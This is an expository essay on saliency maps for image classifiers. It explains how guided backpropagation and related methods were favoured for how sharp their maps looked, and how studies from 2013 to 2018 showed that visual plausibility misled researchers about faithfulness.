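# Visual plausibility as a misleading criterion for judging saliency maps

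## Saliency maps and the two ways of judging them

A saliency map is an image of the same size as a neural network's input, in which each pixel is scored for its importance to the network's output. Researchers make such maps mostly for image classifiers, to find out which parts of a photograph led the network to an answer such as "gazelle". Many methods exist and their maps differ, and from 2014 many researchers chose between them by how the maps looked. They favoured guided backpropagation, whose maps trace an animal in thin, clean lines, over the older maps made of plain derivatives, which tend to look like static.

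In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that guided backpropagation maps barely change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. They also compared the output of several saliency methods with that of an edge detector, an image-processing procedure that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Some of the pictures looked strikingly alike. The maps that looked best carried almost no information about what the network had learned. Understanding how this could happen requires some background on image classifiers and a clear distinction between a map that looks right and one that is right, since viewers easily confuse the two.

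### The classifier and its backward pass

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three if the picture is in colour), and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class on a fixed list. A final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods usually work on the logit, since the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made this point in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they chose which quantity to visualise.

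The network turns pixels into logits through layers of simple operations. The main one is the convolutional filter, a small grid of weights, often three by three, that slides across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the results. For example, a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives zero over a patch of even sky and a large number over a boundary between a dark left side and a bright right side. Training sets the weights. The grid of results is called a feature map, and later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. Filters usually feed into a ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

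The backward pass starts at one logit and works back to the pixels, using the chain rule to compute, layer by layer, how much that logit would change for a tiny change in each unit. If a ReLU's input was positive, a small change in the input changes the output equally, so the gradient passes through unchanged. If the input was negative, a small change leaves the output at zero, so the gradient passed down is zero. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which four units with inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10 receive gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 from the layer above and pass down 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation changes this step by passing a gradient down only if both the gradient and the unit's input are positive.

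### The gradient map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient map, which shows the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. One backward pass computes it. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear model. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. To display the map, they took the absolute values of the derivatives and, in colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

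A picture with two pixels is enough to show what such a map contains. Let the network be

f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂.

The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 and with respect to x₂ is −2, so the gradient map is (3, −2). Brightening the first pixel by one unit raises the output by 3, and brightening the second by one unit lowers it by 2. For the input (5, 5), an even grey, the output is 5 and the map is (3, −2). For (0, 9), one black pixel and one bright one, the output is −18 and the map is still (3, −2). The map changes only when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues use the general version of this example, where the map is (w₁, w₂), to make this point.

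In a linear classifier for full-sized photographs, the gradient map for "dog" is a picture of the classifier's weights, so it is the same whether the photograph shows a dog, a bus or a blank wall. A viewer who expected to see the dog would reject the map, even though it is exactly correct. In a deep network, the derivatives do vary with the input, because different photographs activate different ReLUs. But they still measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and that sensitivity need not follow the outlines of objects in the photograph.

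A gradient map can list the derivatives at one point accurately and still be a poor summary of how the network behaves around that point. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered several explanations for the speckle in gradient maps. One was that the maps are faithful and the scattered pixels really are central to the decision. Another was that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To support the second explanation, they changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivatives at one pixel varied widely while the classification stayed correct.

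### Methods that build on the gradient

Derivatives have a second weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrated in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map assigns the input no importance, even though increasing the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Several later methods try to fix this problem, called saturation, or the speckle, or both.

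**Gradient times input** multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues used it in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and described it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, scores each pixel using a straight line from a baseline picture, usually black, to the picture being explained. It averages the derivative of the network's output with respect to the pixel along that line, then multiplies the average by the pixel's change in value from the baseline to the picture. The scores add up to the difference between the network's output on the picture and its output on the baseline.

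**SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of the picture, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced **Grad-CAM**, which stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map there by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, only 14 by 14 cells in VGG and AlexNet, which is then stretched to the size of the picture.

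**Guided Grad-CAM** is the pixelwise product of the stretched Grad-CAM map and the guided backpropagation map. It keeps the thin lines of guided backpropagation where Grad-CAM is bright and erases them elsewhere.

In the saturated example, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly gives the input a score of 1. The derivative is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the other half, so its average is one half, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1. In the two-pixel network, SmoothGrad changes nothing, because it averages many identical copies of (3, −2). Gradient times input gives (15, −10) for the grey picture and (0, −18) for the black-and-bright one, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same scores.

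These last maps vary with the picture even though the function is the same. That variation is legitimate, since 3 measures how sensitive the output is to the first pixel, while 15 measures how much that pixel contributed to the total. But multiplying by the pixel values can also make a map resemble the photograph for reasons unrelated to the network. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that a black-and-white edge in the input can produce an edge in the product even if the underlying map has none. They also noted that a pixel with the value zero can never show up, so a black ball on a white background stays dark in the map however much the classifier depends on it.

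### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the two standards their usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They were writing about language models, but Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) apply the same terms to image maps in *EvalAttAI*. In their usage, a plausible map highlights the features a human observer thinks are important, while a faithful map highlights the features that are important to the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, defines faithfulness more strictly, requiring a map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

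Either property can occur without the other. Suppose someone trains a network to recognise cars, every car in the training photographs stands on a highway, and the network comes to depend on the road surface alone. (The highway is a stock example of a misleading cue, and Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) use it in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.) A map that highlights the asphalt and leaves the car dark is faithful but implausible, and a viewer who did not know about the training photographs would probably conclude that the saliency method was broken.

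A drawing program with no access to the network could trace the outline of the car in the same photograph. The tracing would be highly plausible, with every bright pixel on the object that the label names, but worthless as an explanation of this network. It would also be the more dangerous of the two pictures, since an engineer who trusted it would expect the network to recognise a car in a driveway. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at it.

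Most real maps fall somewhere between these extremes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

### No answer key

Anyone can check a gradient map for the two-pixel network by reading off the coefficients, but there is nothing comparable to read for an ordinary photograph and trained network. The photograph comes with a label, such as "greyhound", and perhaps a box that a person drew around the dog. The box shows where the dog is but not which pixels the network used. No person can supply that information, because the computation runs through a very large number of weights that nobody set deliberately. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them.

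The chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example of this, a photograph of a dog next to a book, which the network VGG-16 classified as a greyhound with a probability of 35 per cent. The gradient map and SmoothGrad marked the dog and also some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. That result looks absurd, and Grad-CAM may well have failed, but the network may also have been responding to the book. The map alone is not enough to tell which happened.

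Sundararajan and colleagues saw the same ambiguity in the tests meant to replace visual inspection. One test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score drops, but the score may drop because a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Another measures how much of the map falls inside the box around the object, which penalises a correct map whenever the network uses the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish the effects of altering the image from those of a faulty model or a faulty saliency method, so they turned to mathematical axioms.

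Removal tests still provide some evidence. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that over 200 test images, deleting pixels in the order ranked by a Grad-CAM map lowered the predicted class's probability about 2.6 times as fast as deleting them at random. Random deletion also makes holes, so the comparison partly addresses the worry that the holes themselves lower the probability, though holes concentrated on a hand damage a picture differently from holes scattered over the frame. Nielsen and colleagues found that deleting the top-ranked pixels and inserting them into a blank picture gave contradictory results. A thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers have only proxies for it and the proxies rest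 on different assumptions.

Part of the trouble is that "importance" can mean more than one quantity, so researchers would have to agree on which question a map should answer before they could make an answer key. In the linear example, 3 and 15 are both correct values for the first pixel. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observes that the field has no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and that "why husky?" and "why husky and not Shih-tzu?" call for different maps.

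Inspecting the maps by eye, by contrast, is easy and always produces a judgment. Smilkov and colleagues openly wrote that, because they had no ground truth, they would follow earlier work and inspect the maps for two qualities. One was class sensitivity: in a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey. This at least tests whether the map depends on the output being explained. The other was visual coherence, meaning, for example, that the highlights fall on the object of interest and not the background. They also chose the noise level for SmoothGrad by eye, so they used visual impressions both to design the method and to evaluate it. The map that highlighted the highway fails the test of visual coherence, but the drawing program's tracing of the car passes, even though the program had no access to the network.

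## How guided backpropagation was introduced, 2013–2014

Guided backpropagation grew out of work on what individual units in a trained image classifier respond to, a narrower question than why the network assigns a photograph to a class. A classifier contains thousands of units, each strongly active on some pictures and inactive on others. First-layer units are easy to study because their filters act directly on pixels and can be printed as small pictures. Deeper units take their inputs from other units, so a viewer learns very little from their printed weights. One alternative is to start at a chosen unit and carry a signal back through the layers to the pixels.

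### The deconvnet

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (November 2013), Zeiler and Fergus used a backward pass called a deconvnet to show which pattern in a photograph had activated a given unit. Zeiler and others had designed deconvnets two years earlier to learn features without labels, but Zeiler and Fergus used theirs only to examine an already trained network.

The user first runs a photograph through the network, picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The deconvnet then works downwards. At each layer it undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU to the signal, and applies the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. Zeiler and Fergus justified this ReLU by arguing that feature maps are never negative after the forward ReLU, so reconstructed feature maps should not be negative either. This argument concerns what a valid feature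 map looks like and does not show that the resulting numbers measure how much each pixel influenced the chosen activation.

The deconvnet also has to undo max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. For example, a two-by-two block containing 1, 5, 0 and 2 becomes a single 5. To reverse this step, the deconvnet needs to know which of the four cells held the maximum. That position can't be recovered from the 5 alone, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of every maximum during the forward pass and called these records switches. The deconvnet uses the switch to put the signal back in the cell that held the 5, and puts zeros in the other three.

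The switches come from one particular photograph, so the reconstruction resembles a small piece of that photograph, as Zeiler and Fergus noted. In their earlier paper, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (January 2013), deconvnet pictures of a network with max-pooling contained many of the edges in the input, while pictures of a network with average pooling, which has no maxima to locate, showed no discernible structure. This suggests that at least some of the sharpness came from the positions recorded in the switches.

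The pictures were still useful. For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest activations beside the image patches that caused them. In one case the patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass behind the objects. The pictures also revealed faults in the first two layers of an influential earlier network. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four, and the new network classified images more accurately.

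They also checked the pictures directly by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the activity of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the reconstruction, and they took this to validate their other visualisations. The check covered only three photographs, and a grey square is much coarser than the lines in a deconvnet picture. It supports the claim that the picture is in the right place but does not show whether the individual lines mean anything.

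The same experiment showed that a feature map and a class score can depend on different parts of a photograph. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to some text on the car, while the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest feature map responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to a dog. Even an accurate picture of what activated those feature maps would have explained the classification poorly.

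### The gradient map as an alternative

A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published the gradient map, which starts from a class score. They expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and they tested this in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where entrants had to draw a box around the object in each photograph. They used the map to mark some pixels as likely object and others as likely background, used a segmentation program to extend the two regions by colour, and drew a box around the largest piece of foreground. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent. The winner's was 29.9 per cent, but the winning system was trained on more than image labels. Their own entry from the year before, which was also trained with full supervision, had done worse, at 50.0 per cent.

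This result shows that gradient maps contain information about where objects are. It is weaker evidence about individual pixels, because the segmentation program also helped locate the objects.

Simonyan and colleagues also compared their backward pass with the deconvnet, layer by layer. At a convolutional layer, both apply the same flipped filters. At a max-pooling layer, both send the signal to the position of the maximum, since a tiny change in any smaller value does not affect the block's output. The two procedures differ only at the ReLU, so the deconvnet is ordinary backpropagation with a different ReLU rule. Guided backpropagation came from changing that rule again.

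### A network without switches

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, which they posted in December 2014 and presented in a workshop track the following year. The paper is mainly about whether image classifiers need max-pooling. The researchers replaced each pooling layer with a convolutional layer whose filter moves two positions at a time, which shrinks the feature map just as pooling does. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their network had an error rate of 9.08 per cent without extra training images, the lowest in their comparison. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the error rate was 41.2 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for a well-known network with about six times as many parameters.

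Near the end of the paper, Springenberg and colleagues used visualisations to get a first impression of how well an input can be approximately reconstructed from the activity of a network without pooling. Such a network has no switches, so they could run the deconvnet without an image. This produced recognisable patterns for the first three layers but no sharp or recognisable structure for higher layers.

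Springenberg and colleagues' explanation was that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, while a unit in a high layer responds to many. No single picture can represent a unit that is active for dogs' heads in any pose, for example. The backward pass therefore needs information from a particular photograph to produce a reasonable reconstruction from such a unit. The deconvnet gets that information only from the switches, because its ReLU rule depends only on the signal from the layer above. Guided backpropagation also uses information about which units were active on the photograph, and Springenberg and colleagues suggested that this pattern of activity takes the place of the switches.

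An experiment in Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* later supported this suggestion. They studied the same ReLU rule under the name DeSaliNet and discarded the switches by always returning the signal to the middle of its block. The photograph's structure was still easy to recognise, and they judged the picture arguably crisper than one from a deconvnet with switches.

### The three rules at a ReLU

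Suppose a layer has four units. On the forward pass their inputs are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and on the backward pass the gradients arriving from the layer above are −1, 2, 4 and −3. Each method handles the units separately, either passing a unit's gradient down or replacing it with zero.

| | Condition for passing the number down | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's input | | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
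| Incoming gradient | | −1 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| **Gradient** | Input is positive | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Deconvnet** | Incoming gradient is positive | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Guided backpropagation** | Both are positive | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active, and raising its activity would lower the score. Its true gradient is −1, but the other two methods set it to zero. Unit 2 was inactive on this photograph and contributed nothing to the score, so its true gradient is zero, but the deconvnet still passes down a 2. Unit 3 was active and raised the score, so all three methods keep the 4. Unit 4 was inactive and would not have raised the score, so all three methods give zero.

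Within one layer, the rules produce different values for only a couple of numbers, but those numbers feed into the next layer down, where each rule is applied again. After a dozen layers, the maps can look entirely different. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

A network with a single pixel shows how far an imputed gradient can be from the true one. Let two units both receive the pixel's value x, and let the output be

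f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x).

At x = 1, both units are active. The first receives a gradient of 2 and the second a gradient of −3. Ordinary backpropagation adds them and gives −1, which is correct, since brightening the pixel by a small amount lowers the output by the same amount. Guided backpropagation sets the −3 to zero and gives 2, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size.

In *Understanding How ConvNets See*, Guerzhoy (2016) gave students in a machine learning course a sensible reason to discard negative gradients. A pixel affects a deep unit through many intermediate units. If the deep unit responds to kittens, the same pixel may fit a kitten in one position and count against a kitten in another, so its effects can cancel and leave a gradient near zero. Guerzhoy treats units as detectors of image features, so someone who wants to know what a unit detects can ignore whatever suppresses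 it by setting negative gradients to zero.

McAllester (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Networks*, likewise taught that guided backpropagation considers only paths that activate the unit at every step. This slightly oversimplifies the rule, which acts on the total gradient arriving at each unit, so a suppressing path is kept wherever stronger activating paths outweigh it.

### The evidence in the 2014 paper

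Springenberg and colleagues needed switches to compare guided backpropagation with the deconvnet on equal terms, so they added two-by-two max-pooling to their network after training. They visualized the largest activation in the last convolutional layer for four photographs, using ordinary backpropagation, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. They made a similar comparison for the layer just before the final probabilities. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

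They recognised that adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, a network trained with max-pooling from the start, again with four photographs. Guided backpropagation still gave what they called "cleaner" visualisations. In the paper's closing discussion, they wrote that the method produced "sharper" pictures of descriptive image regions than earlier methods.

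The control addressed a real objection, but both comparisons were judged by eye. Springenberg and colleagues wrote that their change made reconstructions significantly more accurate, but they did not compare the reconstructions numerically with anything else. They did not cover part of a photograph to see whether the unit's activity fell, as Zeiler and Fergus had, or use the maps to locate objects. Every quantitative result in the paper concerns classification. Judging visualisations by eye was common practice at the time. The 2018 review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* called the subjective interpretation of visualisations a major limitation and observed that it typically relies on visual inspection by a method's own authors.

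Springenberg and colleagues offered a reasonable amount of evidence for their stated purpose, which was to show which part of an image most strongly activates a unit. The visualisation was a side contribution to a paper whose main claims were supported by error rates. A researcher studying a unit could also look at many pictures together, and for two of the middle layers the paper shows each filter with the ten image patches that activated it most. If the ten patches show dogs, a sharp picture makes it easier to guess whether the unit responds to the ears or the eyes, and a wrong guess does little harm. No one would have found it suspicious that the picture looked like the photograph, because the stated aim was to reconstruct part of the photograph.

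A picture of what activates a unit should change when someone selects a different unit, but a sharp picture may not. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet, another standard classifier. They kept the switches and the record of active ReLUs from one photograph and started the backward pass from the most active unit, from a second unit chosen at random, and from a random mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, particularly for the deeper layers. The gradient map did no better than the other two methods, so the guided rule was not the only cause. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that all three methods give poor direct descriptions of individual units. When a researcher picks the photographs that activate a unit most, much of what the pictures seem to reveal about the unit comes from the choice of photographs.

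Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured whether sharper maps located objects better. On 4,276 photographs with hand-drawn outlines, they used each type of map to start a segmentation program and scored the overlap between its result and the true outline. With AlexNet, the gradient map scored 57.1 per cent, the guided map 55.6 and the deconvnet map 48.3. A blurred spot that was the same for every photograph scored 46.3. The guided maps were much crisper than the gradient maps but located objects no better, though Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that this segmentation program works best with diffuse maps.

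### From units to classes

The guided rule can be applied to output units as well as to units in the middle of a network. Springenberg and colleagues included the logits, the units just before a classifier's final probabilities, in their comparisons. They called the results descriptive image regions and did not claim to have explained why the network preferred one class to another. But a sharp image of a dog computed from the logit for "dog" looks very much like such an explanation.

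The method is poorly suited to that use. A network's choice between "husky" and "Shih-tzu" depends on the evidence for and against each class, but guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU. It can also give a positive score to a pixel that lowers the logit, as the one-pixel network shows. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) nevertheless wrote in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that it gave the sharpest pictures of the features important for classification. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* traced its sharp lines to a partial recovery of the input unrelated to the network's decision, but *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) still uses it to interpret class logits.

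## Why researchers kept preferring the sharp maps, 2015–2017

After researchers began explaining classifications with guided backpropagation, they had to compare it with a growing number of other methods, and they mostly did so by looking at the maps. In a footnote to *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) gave the usual reason, that the performance of a visualisation method is hard to measure and no standard measure existed. Most of the team worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, and they wanted a fast way to see which parts of the road a network used to steer a car. VisualBackProp averages the feature maps in each layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the previous layer's average, multiplies the two and repeats this until it reaches the pixels.

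The VisualBackProp paper compared its masks with those of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score among the input pixels. The masks looked very similar, and VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per image instead of 24.6. The paper measured the speed but not the similarity. VisualBackProp also starts at the last convolutional layer rather than at an output, so in a classifier with a thousand classes, it produces the same mask for every class. A reader who sees one convincing mask per photograph cannot tell that the mask does not depend on the class.

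### SmoothGrad and its two visual criteria

Smilkov and colleagues described this practice most openly. They judged maps by two criteria, visual coherence and class sensitivity, and cited five earlier papers as precedent, including those that introduced the gradient map, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (2017) visually compared the coherence of SmoothGrad, the gradient map, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on a random sample of 200 photographs. It found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the gradient map and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was "prone to failure", especially on photographs with a uniform background. The paper does not report how many maps failed or how many people looked at them, so the size of these differences is unknown.

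*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* tested class sensitivity on photographs with at least two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog. The researchers made a map for each class, rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. A pixel that scores 0.9 in the dog map and 0.1 in the cat map gets 0.8 and appears in colour, while a pixel that scores 0.9 in both gets 0 and stays grey. A method that ignores the class therefore produces a plain grey picture, and a viewer can recognise that failure without knowing which pixels the network used. On the photographs displayed in the paper, SmoothGrad separated the classes best and guided backpropagation seemed to do worst. The researchers left the reason as an open question.

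The sharpest maps came last on the only criterion that depends on the output being explained. The evidence was only a handful of photographs, but it suggested a basic defect. Smilkov and colleagues nonetheless treated guided backpropagation as worth improving, and reported that SmoothGrad made its maps more coherent.

The researchers also chose display settings for how the maps looked. On ImageNet photographs, they used the absolute values of the gradients because the pictures were clearer. They capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile because a few very large values could otherwise make the rest of the map almost black. These are sensible ways to make a map legible, but they also mean that some of a viewer's impression comes from processing unrelated to the network.

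### The Grad-CAM studies with human viewers

A year before SmoothGrad, Selvaraju and colleagues had measured class sensitivity with human viewers. They took photographs containing exactly two labelled categories from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and made maps for a chosen category. They then asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, which category each map depicted. According to the workshop version of the paper, the workers chose between the two categories in the photograph, so a viewer who guessed would be right half the time.

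The study used 90 pairs of photograph and category, and nine workers judged each map. In a second study, workers compared the reliability of two networks. In a third, the researchers compared the maps with the effect of covering parts of the photograph.

| Measure | Guided backpropagation | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who named the right category (chance: 50%) | 44.44% | 61.23% |
| Rated reliability of VGG-16 against AlexNet, from −2 to +2 | +1.00 | +1.27 |
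| Rank correlation with occlusion | 0.168 | 0.261 |

With guided backpropagation, viewers did slightly worse than chance, giving 360 correct answers out of 810 when guessing would give about 405. The shortfall may mean little, because nine answers about the same map are not independent. It could also come from the study's design. If the maps for both categories look the same and viewers always name the more prominent object, they will be right exactly half the time when they see maps for both categories. If they see a map for only one category per image, they will be right less often if the researchers happened to pick the less prominent one more often. The full paper describes maps for both categories, and the workshop version describes maps for only one. Either way, viewers could not tell from a guided backpropagation map which class it was meant to explain.

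Guided Grad-CAM did better, but viewers still chose the wrong category almost four times in ten. With the deconvnet alone, they chose correctly 53.33 per cent of the time. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore remarked that guided backpropagation was "more aesthetically pleasing" than the deconvnet but apparently less class-sensitive. They believed they were the first to measure that difference.

This test was good in one respect, since each question had a right answer that did not depend on taste. But it measured only whether a map pointed to the named object. A program that outlined whichever object a user named would score close to 100 per cent without access to the network.

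In the reliability study, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers a map from VGG-16 and a map from AlexNet, along with the name of the predicted object, and asked which network seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL against 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers could not judge by which network was right, and they varied which network came first. A score of +1 meant that VGG-16 was slightly more reliable, and +2 meant clearly more reliable. The workshop paper describes the +1.27 for Guided Grad-CAM as "clearly more reliable", although it is much closer to "slightly".

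Workers did prefer the better network with both kinds of map, which suggests that the two networks' maps differed visibly. This finding could be useful to someone choosing between networks. It does not show that the maps were faithful, because the workers had no information about which pixels either network had used and could judge only by how the maps looked. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, which may make one network's maps tidier whatever the network has learned. The workers might well have given the same ratings if they had seen a neat tracing for one network and random noise for the other. Guided backpropagation also received its +1.00 even though viewers in the first study could not use its maps to name the class, so people evidently did not need a class-sensitive map to form an opinion about a network's reliability.

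Only the occlusion study compared the maps with the network's behaviour. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the patches that mattered most were also the brightest in each map. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Guided backpropagation scored 0.168, the lowest of the five methods, and Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.261, the highest, so all five correlations were weak. Covering patches is also a crude way to measure what matters to the network, and the occlusion maps changed with the size of the patch. For display, the researchers favoured patches of 35 by 35 pixels as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance.

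The Grad-CAM researchers also tried using maps to find a fault in a network. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and inferred from its Grad-CAM maps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent. Counting the men and women in the photographs would have pointed to the same remedy, but here at least the researchers tested their interpretation of the maps by retraining the network and measuring the result.

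### Votes for the best-looking map

A later study, *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017), modified Grad-CAM to cover whole objects and several copies of the same object. It showed 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning 250 ImageNet photographs, each with a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map, and asked which map best described the object in the photograph. This question no longer had a right answer, and viewers could also say that the two maps were the same. Each photograph contributed one point, divided among the three answers according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23.

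Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM++ inspired greater trust in the network. But they asked viewers about the object, a question that could have been answered just as well for two hand-made drawings. If the network identifies a snake by its head, the faithful map shows the head, yet viewers answering this question would favour a map of the whole snake. The study also used the five classes that the network recognised most reliably, so it included few cases where a convincing map might have accompanied a wrong prediction.

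The same paper acknowledges in its introduction that human evaluation may not reflect the factors behind a network's decision. It therefore adds measurements, one of which is how far the network's confidence falls when each photograph is dimmed outside the highlighted region. On ImageNet the average fall was 36.84 per cent for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 per cent for Grad-CAM. This is better evidence than the vote, but the result depends partly on the design of the maps, since a map that highlights more of the object also leaves more of the photograph visible.

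Researchers were still using this format in 2020. In *SS-CAM*, Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) asked ten lay viewers which of six maps best explained the object in each of 250 photographs, and reported the votes as an evaluation of human trust. One version of their method came first with 20.60 per cent of the votes.

### Warnings before 2018

Mahendran and Vedaldi had the most direct evidence against the sharp maps. In 2016 they found that the pictures hardly changed with the unit, even when the units stood for different classes. Their gradient maps and guided maps highlighted whatever recognisable object was in the foreground, and selecting the unit for another class did not move the map to another object. They also ran the backward pass through a network with random weights to show that the extent of the picture around a unit depended on the architecture and not on what the network had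 learned. This was a narrower point than the one Adebayo and colleagues made with random weights two years later.

In the same paper, they also praised the clarity of the guided maps and recommended the method for finding foreground objects. Weak class sensitivity does little harm in that task, because the user wants an outline of the object whatever its class.

Selvaraju and colleagues also wrote that guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps for different classes were nearly identical, and they opened their paper with a photograph of a cat and a dog to demonstrate this weakness.

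Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, raised a broader objection, about how maps were judged rather than about class sensitivity. They argued that a map shows what the classifier relies on, so it need not match human intuition or fall on the object. In their example, a map that covers the whole of a handwritten 3 looks reasonable but does not explain why the digit is not an 8. Part of the evidence for a 3 is the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

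They proposed to measure maps by destroying the photograph in the order that the map recommends. Their procedure replaces the highest-scoring square of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, then the next highest, and records the class score f after each step. Let x₀ be the original image and xₖ the image after k replacements. The measure, called the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop over L steps:

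AOPC = [1 / (L + 1)] × Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed from k = 0 to L, then averaged over all images.

If the score starts at 10 and falls to 8 and then 5, the drops are 0, 2 and 5, which average about 2.3. If a map ranks less important squares first, the score might stay at 10 and then fall to 9, for an average drop of about 0.3. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, in 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. LRP, which some of them had helped to develop, produced the largest average drop on all three. The deconvnet came second and the gradient map last. On one collection, the gradient map did worse than a random order.

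The test by Samek and colleagues was a serious alternative to judging by eye, but it gave no reason to abandon sharp maps. It ranked the deconvnet, which alters the backward pass, above the true gradient. Samek and colleagues explained that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a particular direction, not the effect of wiping out a region. They did not test guided backpropagation.

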